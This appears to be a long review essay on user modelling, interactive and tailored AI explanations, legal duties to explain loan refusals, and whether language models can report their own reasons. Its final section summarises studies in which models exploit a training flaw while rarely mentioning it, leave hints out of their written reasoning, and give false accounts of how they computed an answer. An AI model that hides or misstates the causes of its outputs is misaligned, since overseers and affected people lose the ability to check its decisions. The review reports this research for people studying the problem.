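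Self-ratings are also a doubtful standard. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025) compared them with a test. Participants talked to a shopping assistant to find a product that matched a story, such as a camera for photographing distant birds. Beforehand, they rated their own expertise and judged 30 factual statements about that kind of product. The ratings and test scores were only weakly related. Self-described novices found the right product 44% of the time, compared with 36% for self-described experts. When participants were grouped by test score instead, experts did slightly better, at 40% against 36% for novices. These gaps are too small to prove that confident people shop badly, but a system that asks users how much they know should treat the answer with caution.

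Kostric and colleagues then had language models read the conversations and sort users into novices, intermediates and experts. With various prompts, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 were right between 21% and 49% of the time. A smaller model trained for the task reached 52%. The novices were the bottom fifth on the test and the experts the top fifth, so calling everyone intermediate would have been right about 60% of the time if the test conversations had the same mix. The best prompt did beat random guessing on macro-F1, which gives the three levels equal weight, scoring 0.38 compared with about 0.31 for guessing.

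In the conversations, experts mentioned more technical features than novices did (9.0 on average, compared with 6.8) and wrote slightly longer messages, but a talkative novice can easily look like a terse expert. Newer, more capable models may do better than the ones used in both studies, but they would still have to rely on the same weak clues unless they asked the user something.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to spot than missing knowledge. According to *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (2026), earlier studies found that language models infer students' misconceptions better than simple baselines but worse than methods built to represent misconceptions. The human tutors Chi studied also had trouble identifying students' misconceptions.

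### Stereotypes

When a conversation reveals little about what a user knows, a system may rely on what kind of person she seems to be, which can do harm. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues added descriptions of users before factual questions. Language models answered less accurately and less truthfully when the user was described as having less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. A user with weaker English might want simpler words, but she still wants an equally accurate answer.

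Models rarely identify a user's group unless the user states it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked models to infer users' race. Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but only 10% to 15% of the time from dialect and less than 2% from the topics of earlier conversation. A model can still treat users differently even if it can't identify their group. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that prompts in African American English or Singlish received fewer refusals than prompts in standard English, but also more negative content about subjects such as politics and religion.

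Such inferences can be defended, because group membership is sometimes good evidence. A system that explains a prescription, for example, should take into account that its user is a nurse. In Bayesian terms, the group affects only the starting probability, and evidence about the individual can then outweigh it. Suppose that a stereotype lowers the starting probability in the earlier example from 50% to 30%. After the nod and the correct answer, the estimate is 81% instead of 91%, so the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 10. But this happens only if the system asks the question. If it assumes that she doesn't know the fact and explains it at once, she may never get the chance to correct the estimate.

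Designers can reduce the problem by modelling what a user has shown in the conversation instead of who she is. SNAPE-PM uses no demographic information, and it compares her typing with her own average, so it doesn't classify a slow typist as overloaded. But behaviour can still reflect a user's background. If people from some backgrounds more readily say they haven't understood, the program will tend to underestimate their expertise.

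### Privacy

User models also create risks for users. *DAIQ* (2025), a study of how language models infer personal attributes from questions alone, warns that other systems may store and act on these guesses, creating profiles that users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of. The forum post *Language Models Model Us* adds that a system needs a good model of its listener's beliefs to keep up a deception, so better user models would also help a system manipulate people.

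An assistant's ordinary answers can reveal what it has stored about a user, even when the profile itself is hidden. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for working out the stored information from those answers. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland produced a list of spots that suited photographers, and the method inferred that the user was interested in travel photography. Any useful tailoring carries some of this risk, because others can learn something about a person from an answer that fits her closely.

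One remedy is to keep the data on computers that the user or their organisation controls. Watanabe and Ishimaru sent the Slack messages to outside companies' models with the participants' consent, but they say many organisations could not accept this, and they plan to try models that run on an organisation's own computers. That would keep the messages from outsiders, but an employer could still misuse a table of who knows what.

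Another way to find out is to let users see and change what the system believes about them. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a way to read and edit three small language models' internal beliefs about their users, so a panel for correcting such beliefs looks feasible. But those beliefs also affected which requests the models refused. A user who could edit all of them might be able to get around a safeguard, so designers would have to separate the beliefs she may correct, such as how much she knows about a subject, from those the system uses to judge whether a request is safe.

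An explainer can also store less about its user. To teach Quarto, a program needs to know which rules the user has understood and roughly how much she can take in at once. It can delete this information when the lesson ends, but if she comes back next week, it will have to find out again what she knows, perhaps with a test question or two.

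## Whether interactive and tailored explanations improve understanding

Many users say they want to talk to an AI system about its decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, cites a 2022 study in which non-experts were unhappy with fixed explanations and wanted to ask about them in ordinary language. But people can enjoy a conversation without learning much from it, so whether dialogue helps depends on what researchers measure. They mostly measure five things:

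- felt understanding: how well users think they understand the system
- tested understanding: how well they answer questions about it or predict its outputs
- trust: how reliable they consider it
- decision accuracy: how often they decide correctly with its help
- overreliance: how often they follow its advice when it is wrong

An explanation can make someone's decisions more accurate without improving their understanding. Suppose a loan officer judges 60% of applications correctly by herself, and an AI system judges 70% correctly. If a fluent explanation persuades her to accept all of the system's advice, her accuracy rises to 70%, but she now follows its wrong advice too and may understand no more about loans than before.

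A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, such as a higher income for a rejected loan applicant. According to *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people quite consistently say that such explanations help them understand a system, but several studies that tested their understanding found no improvement.

Dialogue and tailoring are also different, although many systems combine them. Dialogue lets the user ask questions or reply, while tailoring means changing the explanation to suit the user. A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer to the same question allows dialogue but doesn't tailor its explanations. A leaflet written for nurses is tailored, even though they can't ask questions or reply.

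### Letting users choose the questions

The simplest kind of dialogue lets users pick questions from a list. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) with 200 people who had no special knowledge of AI. A model predicted people's incomes from a few facts about them, and the participants had to learn to anticipate its predictions.

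Participants first made predictions without help, to measure their intuition. In the learning phase, they predicted the model's output for one person, saw the real output and could study explanations of it. They then made a prediction for a slightly altered version of that person. Finally, they returned to the initial cases. Both groups had access to the same explanations, but one read them all in a report, while the other clicked on questions and saw the answers in a chat window.

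The group that chose questions predicted the model's behavior significantly better at the end. This is good evidence that a modest form of dialogue helps, because both groups had access to the same information but reached it differently. It isn't evidence that tailoring helps, since the program kept no user model and gave fixed answers. Users chose what to read, which may have spared them from reading things they already knew. Clicking may also have kept them more attentive than a long report did.

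A study of self-driving cars had a less encouraging result. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) compared how well four groups understood driving scenarios. The median score was 57 without explanations, 58 with questions and answers alone, 65 with fixed explanations alone, and 65 with both. Questions and answers therefore added nothing measurable to fixed explanations, though the group that had both scored higher on general knowledge of AI than the group that had neither (68 against 64).

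One possible reason is that people don't always know what to ask. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system that explains why a plan cannot meet all of a user's goals, for example why a parent cannot both cook dinner and take the children to an evening match. In a pilot study, lay users struggled to formulate questions, asked only a narrow range of them, and used the explanations less than the designers intended, so the designers added a language model that suggests questions. Mindlin and colleagues' participants had a list of questions from the start, so their success may not carry over to users who must think of their own.

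### Asking about an explanation in one's own words

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, gave people a text box and found clear gains. Their 60 participants saw explanations of how image-recognition models had classified pictures. Most of the explanations highlighted the regions that had influenced the model. Three models gave the same answer for each picture, and participants had to work out from the explanations alone which would be most accurate on new pictures. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

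After a first test, one group reread the explanations for 15 minutes. Another discussed them with LLaVA-1.5, a general model that handles text and images. A third discussed them with a version of LLaVA-1.5 that the researchers had trained further on conversations about explanations, after removing answers that a checking program judged false. Everyone then took the test again. The results below are averaged over the study's four explanation methods, with felt understanding on a scale from 1 to 7.

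| Group | Correct choices, before and after | Felt understanding, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the explanations | 45%, 47% | 4.2, 4.1 |
| Talked to the general model | 46%, 54% | 3.9, 4.7 |
| Talked to the specially trained model | 46%, 67% | 3.9, 5.2 |

The first row matters most for the case for dialogue, because these people spent as long on the explanations as the others did and learned almost nothing more. Extra time therefore can't account for the gains in the other groups. Both chatbots offered free conversation, but raters judged 80% to 87% of the trained model's answers to be factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 70% to 77% for the general model. The general model produced well over half of the trained model's gain in felt understanding but less than half of its gain in correct choices. A chatbot that is wrong about a quarter of the time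 can apparently make people feel better informed without teaching them much.

The questions participants asked suggest that rereading failed because they lacked concepts they couldn't learn from the same page. Of 358 questions, 87 were about basic ideas, such as what a deep learning model is, and another 168 were about the explanations themselves, such as what the colours meant.

Each combination of group and explanation method had only five people, so the figures for any one method are unreliable. The test also favoured users who trusted the explanations, because the researchers chose pictures for which the more accurate models had the more sensible-looking explanations. They did this to find out whether people could read the explanations at all. Trust in the explanations rose from 4.1 to 5.0 among people who used the trained model. But the experiment had no cases where a sensible-looking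 explanation accompanied a bad answer, so it couldn't show whether those people had become easier to mislead.

### Judging loans with an assistant

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, included such cases. They asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant judged ten applications, each listing 11 facts such as income, credit history and the size of the loan. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI system's advice and could change their answer. The researchers picked the applications so that the advice was right for seven and wrong for three. In a pilot study, people working alone got about 60% right.

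Everyone got the advice, but one group got no explanation of it. The other four could consult the same five kinds of explanation:

- which facts mattered most for this applicant
- how a given fact affects creditworthiness in general
- the smallest change that would reverse the advice
- what the system would advise if the facts were different
- the sequence of steps that led to the advice

One of these groups used a dashboard with a tab for each kind of explanation. Another used an assistant that offered questions through menus. A third used a similar assistant that also steered users back to the three facts they had given as their own reasons, to make them compare these with the system's. The last group typed whatever they liked to an assistant built on the language model GPT-4, which chose an explanation and put it into words.

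In the table, "took correct advice" is the share of cases in which people who were wrong at first switched to the system's right answer. "Resisted wrong advice" is the share in which people who were right at first kept their answer when the system was wrong.

| Group | Agreed with the system | Took correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
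| Dashboard | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Menu assistant | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Menu assistant that raised the user's reasons | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Language-model assistant | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

All four groups that got explanations resisted wrong advice significantly less than the group that got none. People without explanations kept a correct answer against wrong advice more than half the time, compared with about one time in nine for those who used the language-model assistant. The language-model group also resisted wrong advice significantly less than the dashboard group. Only the plain menu assistant significantly increased how often people took correct advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group scored below the 70% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

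Because each decision had only two options, average agreement and accuracy together determine how often people accepted right and wrong advice. Users of the language-model assistant agreed with an average of 8.9 pieces of advice out of ten and got 6.3 loans right, so they must have accepted about 6.1 of the seven correct pieces of advice (87%) and 2.8 of the three wrong ones (93%). For people without explanations, the same calculation gives 76% and 70%. Users of the assistant therefore agreed more with both correct and wrong advice, but the difference was about twice as large for wrong advice.

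Nobody could resist wrong advice more than three times, so each person's score rests on very few decisions, and scores varied widely within each group. He and colleagues also added the language-model group after their preregistered study (one whose hypotheses and design were registered before data collection), so chance differences in recruitment may have contributed to that group's result. This problem doesn't affect the fall from 0.57 to between 0.23 and 0.29 in the three preregistered groups.

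### What the loan study found about understanding

The paper's results do not support its abstract's claim that conversation improved understanding of the system more than the dashboard did. People who used the two menu assistants did not rate their understanding significantly higher than dashboard users did, and they did no better on the study's objective measure. The abstract's claim of higher trust is also weak. On one of three trust scales, people with explanations scored higher than people without, but those who had conversations did not differ significantly from those who had a dashboard.

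The objective measure compared the three facts that users named as most important to their decisions with the facts that had mattered most to the system. Users of the language-model assistant scored significantly worse than the other three groups that received explanations. This is surprising, because they asked for the list of important facts more often than users of the menu assistants did. They asked much less often how a single fact affects creditworthiness in general, about 4 times each compared with about 14 for menu users. However, the menus always offered the questions in the same order, which may have inflated the menu users' figure.

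The measure is an imperfect test of understanding because it records what influenced the user, not what influenced the system. Someone who understood the system's reasons but rejected them would score badly. This may also explain why participants who scored higher made more accurate decisions (a correlation of 0.33) but were less likely to resist wrong advice (−0.30), since someone who has adopted the system's reasons will tend to share its mistakes.

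The loan study mainly tests whether conversation helps, because the dashboard it compared with the assistants was already interactive. Conversation seems to have added little. Mindlin and colleagues compared a list of questions with a report that users could only read, and found that interaction helped. The studies also set different goals. Participants in the income study had to predict the model's output, which they could do perfectly without knowing whether it was right. The loan officer needs to know when the system is wrong, and an explanation of its reasons helps only if she can recognise a bad reason.

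### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002. They asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work, and then to rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain the devices had exposed gaps that people had not noticed.

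An AI system's explanation could produce the same illusion. A user who reads that an applicant's credit history mattered most may mistake easily understanding that sentence for knowing how the system weighs credit history against income. She then has no reason to look for cases where the system weighs them badly. Conversation might strengthen the illusion, since a fluent answer to her question leaves her with nothing obvious to ask next.

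Some of the loan results fit this account. The more people felt the explanations had helped them understand the influential facts, the less they resisted wrong advice (a correlation of −0.29), but that feeling was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.05). But He and colleagues did not test for the illusion directly, which would have required asking participants to explain how the system reached its advice and seeing whether their self-ratings dropped. The menu assistants also did not raise felt understanding significantly above the dashboard's level, although one might expect them to if conversation deepened the illusion.

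A simpler possibility is that some users treated the language-model assistant as a second adviser that agreed with the first, since some asked it whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. Others may have got tired. The study took 22 minutes on average without explanations and 62 minutes with the assistant, and people who have spent six minutes on a loan may accept an answer more readily. A newer model than GPT-4 might choose better explanations, but it would probably also write more persuasive ones.

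### Asking a language model to adapt

Rohlfing and colleagues' account of co-construction predicts that explainers explain better when they monitor the listener and adjust their help accordingly. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024. The analysis covered 277 people who chatted with the model for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle. For some participants, the researchers instructed the model only to act as an explainer. For others, they also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use both.

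With the longer instructions, the model asked more questions about what people already knew and whether they were following. Participants sent slightly more messages (9.3 on average, compared with 8.2), volunteered more information, and rated the model as more responsive (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.7).

They understood the material no better than people who had the plain explainer. They answered 74.6% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 75.1%, and scored 69.5%, compared with 67.0%, on questions that required them to apply what they had learned. Neither difference was significant. In both groups, people's ratings of their own understanding rose by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale.

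Every participant had a conversation, so the result concerns tailoring within a dialogue and doesn't show whether dialogue works better than reading. It also doesn't show whether tailoring is useless or the model was bad at it. Fichtel and colleagues looked at 14 conversations in which people signalled that they hadn't understood. On a standard index of reading difficulty, the model's next explanations became 15% simpler for sleep and 14% simpler for black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto. Making an explanation harder to read when someone hasn't understood is not scaffolding, whatever the model was instructed to do. The human tutors who benefited from knowing their pupils had accurate information about them, whereas this model had to gather it from typed messages in a quarter of an hour.

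Fichtel and colleagues see a hint that adaptation may have improved understanding for some people, but too inconsistently to show in the average. In the group with the longer instructions, fewer people scored near the middle of the range and more scored well above or below it. However, the difference in spread was small (a standard deviation of 16.6 points compared with 15.6), and it reflects more low scores as much as more high ones.

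People who did more of the explaining themselves understood the topic slightly better, which may be a more useful clue. This is only a correlation, and people who already understand a topic find it easier to explain. But the finding fits other research on learning, and Rozenblit and Keil also exposed the illusion of explanatory depth by asking people to explain.

### Explanations for different kinds of reader

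A system can also tailor an explanation to the kind of reader expected, before any conversation begins. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, describe a program that explains work plans for teams of robots and people on a building site and a farm. Its three reader profiles are AI experts, experts in a field such as finance, and non-experts. The program uses the profile, earlier readers' reactions and an estimate of the reader's attention to set the explanation's level of detail, formality and format, and a language model writes it.

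To check whether the tailoring was visible, the researchers showed all 72 explanations to five academics with a background in computer science and asked which of the three profiles each was for. They identified the intended profile in 49.8% of responses for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, compared with 33% expected by chance. The tailoring was therefore partly visible, but the readers did worst with explanations for non-experts, who need tailoring most. For the farm, they recognised 90% of the explanations intended for AI experts and only 23% of those intended for non-experts. Five computer scientists may also be poor judges of what a non-expert finds easy.

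This result concerns whether a reader can detect tailoring, not whether tailoring helps. Beginners could learn nothing from an explanation that is clearly meant for them.

A separate survey of 32 people came closer. Each person read an explanation written for their profile, rated its detail, tone and format, changed the settings if they wanted, and rated a second explanation that followed those choices. Across the three ratings for the building site, AI experts raised 21 scores, lowered 10 and left 14 unchanged. Non-experts raised 16, lowered 13 and left 10 unchanged. The four experts in other fields lowered 7 and raised 3. Most people said the second explanation helped them understand the plan better, but nobody tested their understanding, and reading a second explanation of the same plan might help whatever its style.

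The language model also did not always write in the style that the program specified. Of the 19 people whose first building-site explanation was supposed to be highly detailed, 12 described it as a summary. So a user may not get the right level of detail even when the program chooses it.

Other evidence on adaptive explanations is mixed. Mindlin and colleagues cite work by Agnes Axelsson and Gabriel Skantze, whose system presented works of art, as evidence that adaptive explanations do not consistently produce more understanding than fixed ones. *Less or More* (2025) studied explanations of AI recommendations on very small devices and found that users preferred explanations that were always visible to ones that appeared only when the system determined they were necessary. This result is about preference rather than understanding, and about when to explain more than what to say, but it suggests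 that users notice when a system is wrong about what they need.

A cleaner test of tailoring, which none of these experiments ran, would give half the participants an explanation tailored to their own profile and the other half one tailored to somebody else's, then test everyone on the same questions. Both groups would get explanations of similar quality, so a difference in scores would have to come from the match between explanation and participant.

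### When the content makes the difference

Some of the gains credited to dialogue or tailoring may come from the explanation's content. In 2013 Todd Kulesza and colleagues studied how people learned how a music recommendation program works. They distinguished an explanation's soundness, which is how truthfully it describes the system, from its completeness, which is how much of the system it describes. An explanation that names one real reason out of ten is sound but incomplete, while one that covers all ten with a simplified formula is complete but less sound. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, the 17 participants, none of them experts, understood the program better when they could see the whole process behind its recommendations. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness.

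This is a reason to be wary of selecting only a cause or two. But the participants wanted to understand how the program worked in general so that they could correct it, and a user who asks why it played one song may need much less. Because the study had so few participants, it is better evidence that the two properties have different effects than of the size of those effects.

Terfloth and colleagues varied the content of face-to-face explanations. Five trained explainers taught Quarto to 104 participants who had never played it. Some explained mainly the game's pieces, board and rules. Some explained mainly what matters in playing it, such as strategy. Others covered both and connected them, for instance by pointing out how a rule creates a tactical opportunity.

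All three groups did about equally well on factual questions. On questions that asked them to choose a move or judge a position, people who had heard the connected explanation did better than the other two groups combined (*p* = 0.030). The effect was moderate, at just under half a standard deviation, but fragile. The test had only six such questions, the three groups did not differ significantly when compared separately, and the combined difference is no longer significant if the researchers include two participants they had excluded for inattention (*p* = 0.111). The connected explanations also averaged 7.6 minutes, compared with 4.4 for those about the rules, though those about strategy were longer still.

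This experiment doesn't show whether dialogue or tailoring helps, because every participant had a conversation and the researchers chose the emphasis in advance, without regard to what the listener wanted. It does suggest that an explainer who knows nothing about a listener can still help them use what they learn by linking how a thing works to why that matters.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* reports a similar gain from an explanation's content alone. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values significantly improved tested understanding compared with no explanation, but a single counterfactual, such as one income at which the bank would have approved the loan, did not. Ranges may have helped because they also tell the user something about other applicants. Explanations helped people decide when they came with the AI system's prediction, but people carried little of that understanding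 over to cases where they had to decide without the AI system.

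## When a well-chosen explanation misleads

An explainer who selects causes to suit a listener can also leave some out for her own benefit. Some critics would therefore let explainers choose only by truth and causal weight, meaning how much each cause contributed. Miller would also let them consider simplicity, generality and coherence. If a designer wants a system to report the most likely causes, he says, these criteria can help it choose among them. But if the designer wants users to trust the system, they should count "beside or even above likelihood". He suggests that a simpler explanation, which users understand and accept, may build more trust than a more likely one.

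### Trust and likelihood

The best argument for giving a simpler explanation that is less likely to be true is that an explanation doesn't help someone who can't follow it. Suppose a support program can explain a fault in two ways. The detailed explanation is 90% likely to be true, but only 40 users in 100 would understand and accept it. The simple one is 80% likely to be true, and 75 would accept it. On average, 36 users in 100 would end up with a true explanation if the program gave the detailed one, and 60 if it gave the simple one. Doctors were reluctant to use MYCIN, which diagnosed well but explained itself badly. This suggests that bad explanations can keep people from using an accurate program.

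The main objection is that, in the same figures, the number of users who believe something false rises from 4 to 15. The simple explanation is still better if a false belief does as much harm as a true one does good, but it is worse if the harm is more than about 2.2 times the good. The harm could easily be that large for a diagnosis, though it may never be for a song recommendation. A designer whose goal is trust would not notice this harm, because she counts all 75 users as successes, including the 15 who are wrong.

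The argument for simplicity also depends on the cause of the program's output being uncertain. If the program has a record of what produced the output, that record is a reason to think a simpler but less likely explanation is false.

Coherence is riskier than simplicity, because an explanation that fits what the listener already believes will also fit her mistaken beliefs. Miller calls truth conditions necessary for a good explanation, but defines them in a footnote as facts that are true or that the listener considers likely. Read literally, this definition lets an explanation meet the condition by matching a false belief. Miller probably didn't intend that, but a program that learned from which explanations users accepted could gradually start matching their false beliefs, even if nobody intended it.

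Some evidence suggests that using unsound explanations to win people's trust would fail. In Kulesza's small study of a music recommender, as Miller summarises it, explanations that were complete but unsound reduced people's trust in the program. Trust is also worth having only if people trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, explanations increased people's agreement with wrong advice as well as with right advice.

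Miller extends the idea from explanations to actions. He suggests that an agent might choose an action that is less likely to achieve its goal if that action has fewer causes to cite and serves other goals the observer knows about. For instance, a delivery robot could take a slower route because people find it easier to understand. This seems less troubling than a simplified explanation, since the robot's account of its route would be accurate and its owner could see how much time the detour added.

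### One refused loan and three bad explanations

An invented case helps separate the ways an explanation can mislead. Nadia applies for a loan to buy a used car. The lender's system awards points for four factors and requires a total of 160. She gets 120, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Factor | Nadia | Maximum | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
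| Debts compared with income | 20 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 60 | 35 | 50 |
| Age of the car | 30 | 50 | 36 | 35 |
| Payments made on time | 45 | 50 | 40 | 38 |
| Total | 120 | 230 | 161 | 163 |

The lender's assistant could tell her that she was refused because of missed payments. This explanation is false, since she did better than most people on that factor. But it is simple and familiar, and if she remembers paying one bill late, she will probably believe it. She may then spend a year paying every bill on the day it arrives, which can earn her at most five more points.

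The lender could instead tell her that the car is too old. That is true, because the car's age did lower her score, but it is a minor cause of the refusal. If she finds a newer car, she will gain at most 20 points, and the lender will refuse her again. The explanation still misleads her because she assumes, as Grice would expect, that a cooperative speaker who gives one reason gives the main one.

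The third possibility is that the assistant cites her short credit history. This is also true, and history is where she falls furthest behind compared with all applicants, by 25 points. But suppose the lender's records still include a loan she has repaid, and that without it she would have scored 65 for her debts and passed. If the assistant had mentioned her debts, she would probably have asked for the figure and found the error. Since it mentioned her history, she will wait a few years and apply again, and the true explanation will have served the lender by helping it avoid a dispute.

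That example is a problem for the critics because the assistant followed their rule by citing a true cause with the greatest weight. But a cause's weight depends on who the applicant is compared with. Against applicants who just passed, Nadia was 30 points behind because of her debts and only 10 behind because of her history. An explainer who can choose the comparison can therefore often choose which cause counts as the main one.

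An explanation can serve the explainer without misleading anyone. If a lender sells debt advice, both it and Nadia gain when it tells her about her debts. Harding and colleagues' measure of goodness sensibly separates misleading explanations from those that merely serve the explainer, because it depends on whether the listener can expect to do better or worse after hearing the answer. Nadia does worse after hearing about her history than she would have after hearing about her debts.

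### The American duty to give principal reasons

Lawmakers have had to settle some of these questions, because refused applicants want reasons and lenders would often prefer not to discuss them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, explains how. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator.)

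The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, and they must include every principal reason. There is no fixed number, but according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If a lender scores an application and then has an employee review it, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An accurate list of what lowered the applicant's credit score isn't enough, because it doesn't explain why the lender refused the application.

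The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of people who scored at or just above the pass mark or of all applicants. The last two columns of Nadia's table show these two comparisons. The foil of the why-question is narrow approval in the first method and the typical applicant in the second. The two methods put Nadia's reasons in a different order, and a lender may use either, or another method that gives similar results.

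The American rule requires lenders to select reasons by their truth and causal weight, against a foil that the lender chooses. What the applicant knows or finds plausible hardly matters. A lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the car even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. This is nearly the opposite of Miller's advice on winning trust.

The rule forbids the lender from blaming Nadia's missed payments. It also forbids giving the assistant's answer about her history as the only reason, because her debts were a principal reason on either method. It does less to keep out minor causes. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice could list "age of automobile" beside "length of credit history" and "debts" without showing that the car hardly mattered. The word "debts" alone also might not make her think of the repaid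 loan.

The duty still applies, although the regulator has withdrawn some of its guidance on AI. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* lists two circulars on refusals among the documents the CFPB withdrew on 12 May 2025. One, from 2022, concerned credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In the other, from 2023, the CFPB told lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from its sample checklist unless those reasons were specific and accurate. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* adds that the CFPB did not question what the documents said.

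The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* describes changes in three other areas, including whether lenders are liable for policies with unequal effects. Liput's trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports a new circular from May 2026 that repeats the duty for machine-learning models. The column gives the circular's number as 2026-03 and may have confused it with the withdrawn 2022-03, since the numbers are so similar.

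Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. This requirement barely selects among causes. It would suit Nadia very well because the data would include the repaid loan, but she would have to find it among everything else the system used.

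### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the leading European case, a mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract that would have cost about €10 a month, because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked what the agency had to do in practice.

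In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must concisely and intelligibly explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The person has to be able to understand which of her data the system used and how. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

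This implies another selection rule. The word "actually" means the explanation must still be true, but the explainer then has to choose what this listener can understand. The suggested method is to pick causes that, had they been different, would have changed the outcome. Nadia was 40 points short. A perfect credit history would have given her only 35 more, so the lender could not cite it as the change that would have reversed the refusal. Only her debts could have made up the difference alone, so the method selects the cause that the self-serving assistant left out.

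Several combinations of smaller changes would also have got Nadia to 160, so the lender could choose which to mention. A counterfactual can also be true but useless, as when a lender tells a 20-year-old that she would have passed with 15 years of credit history. The ruling offers one protection that doesn't depend on the applicant. A company that considers its method a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

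### Whether language models can report their own reasons

Nadia's lender can follow any of these rules because her points are on record. If a language model had refused her application, the lender would have no such record. It could ask the model why, but researchers have found that models' explanations of their own answers often leave out the factors that produced those answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When adding the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In another experiment, models learned in training to earn points by exploiting a flaw in the task. The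 models exploited the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Whereas the models above left out a cause, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one that gave a false cause. The researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network estimated the total while another part worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding six and nine and carrying the one. That explanation is simple and general and fits what people learned at school, so it would do well on all three of Miller's criteria.

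Models have some ability to report on themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At the best setting, the model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is hard to explain if models always invent their self-reports, but the success rate is too low for a lender to rely on them.

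One reply is that the hint experiment was too easy. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing anything down, but to solve a hard problem it has to reason in writing, where people can read it. In support of this, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide their reasoning on tasks they could not do without it. But there may now be fewer such tasks, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

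A system cannot select a cause that it cannot report, so every view about selection needs another way to find the causes. A lender can change one fact at a time and run the application again, much as Tekkesinoglu and Kunze's program removed the cars from a picture. This test doesn't rely on the model to report its causes truthfully, but it can still miss some. If Nadia's high debts and short history were each enough for the model to refuse her, changing either alone would leave the refusal in place, and neither would seem to matter. The lender would have to change them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of facts.

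Kim and colleagues suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery. If researchers disable a mechanism cited in the model's explanation and its output stays the same, the explanation is false. This is a promising way to check explanations in a laboratory, but lenders are unlikely to do it for every loan they refuse.

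### Safeguards

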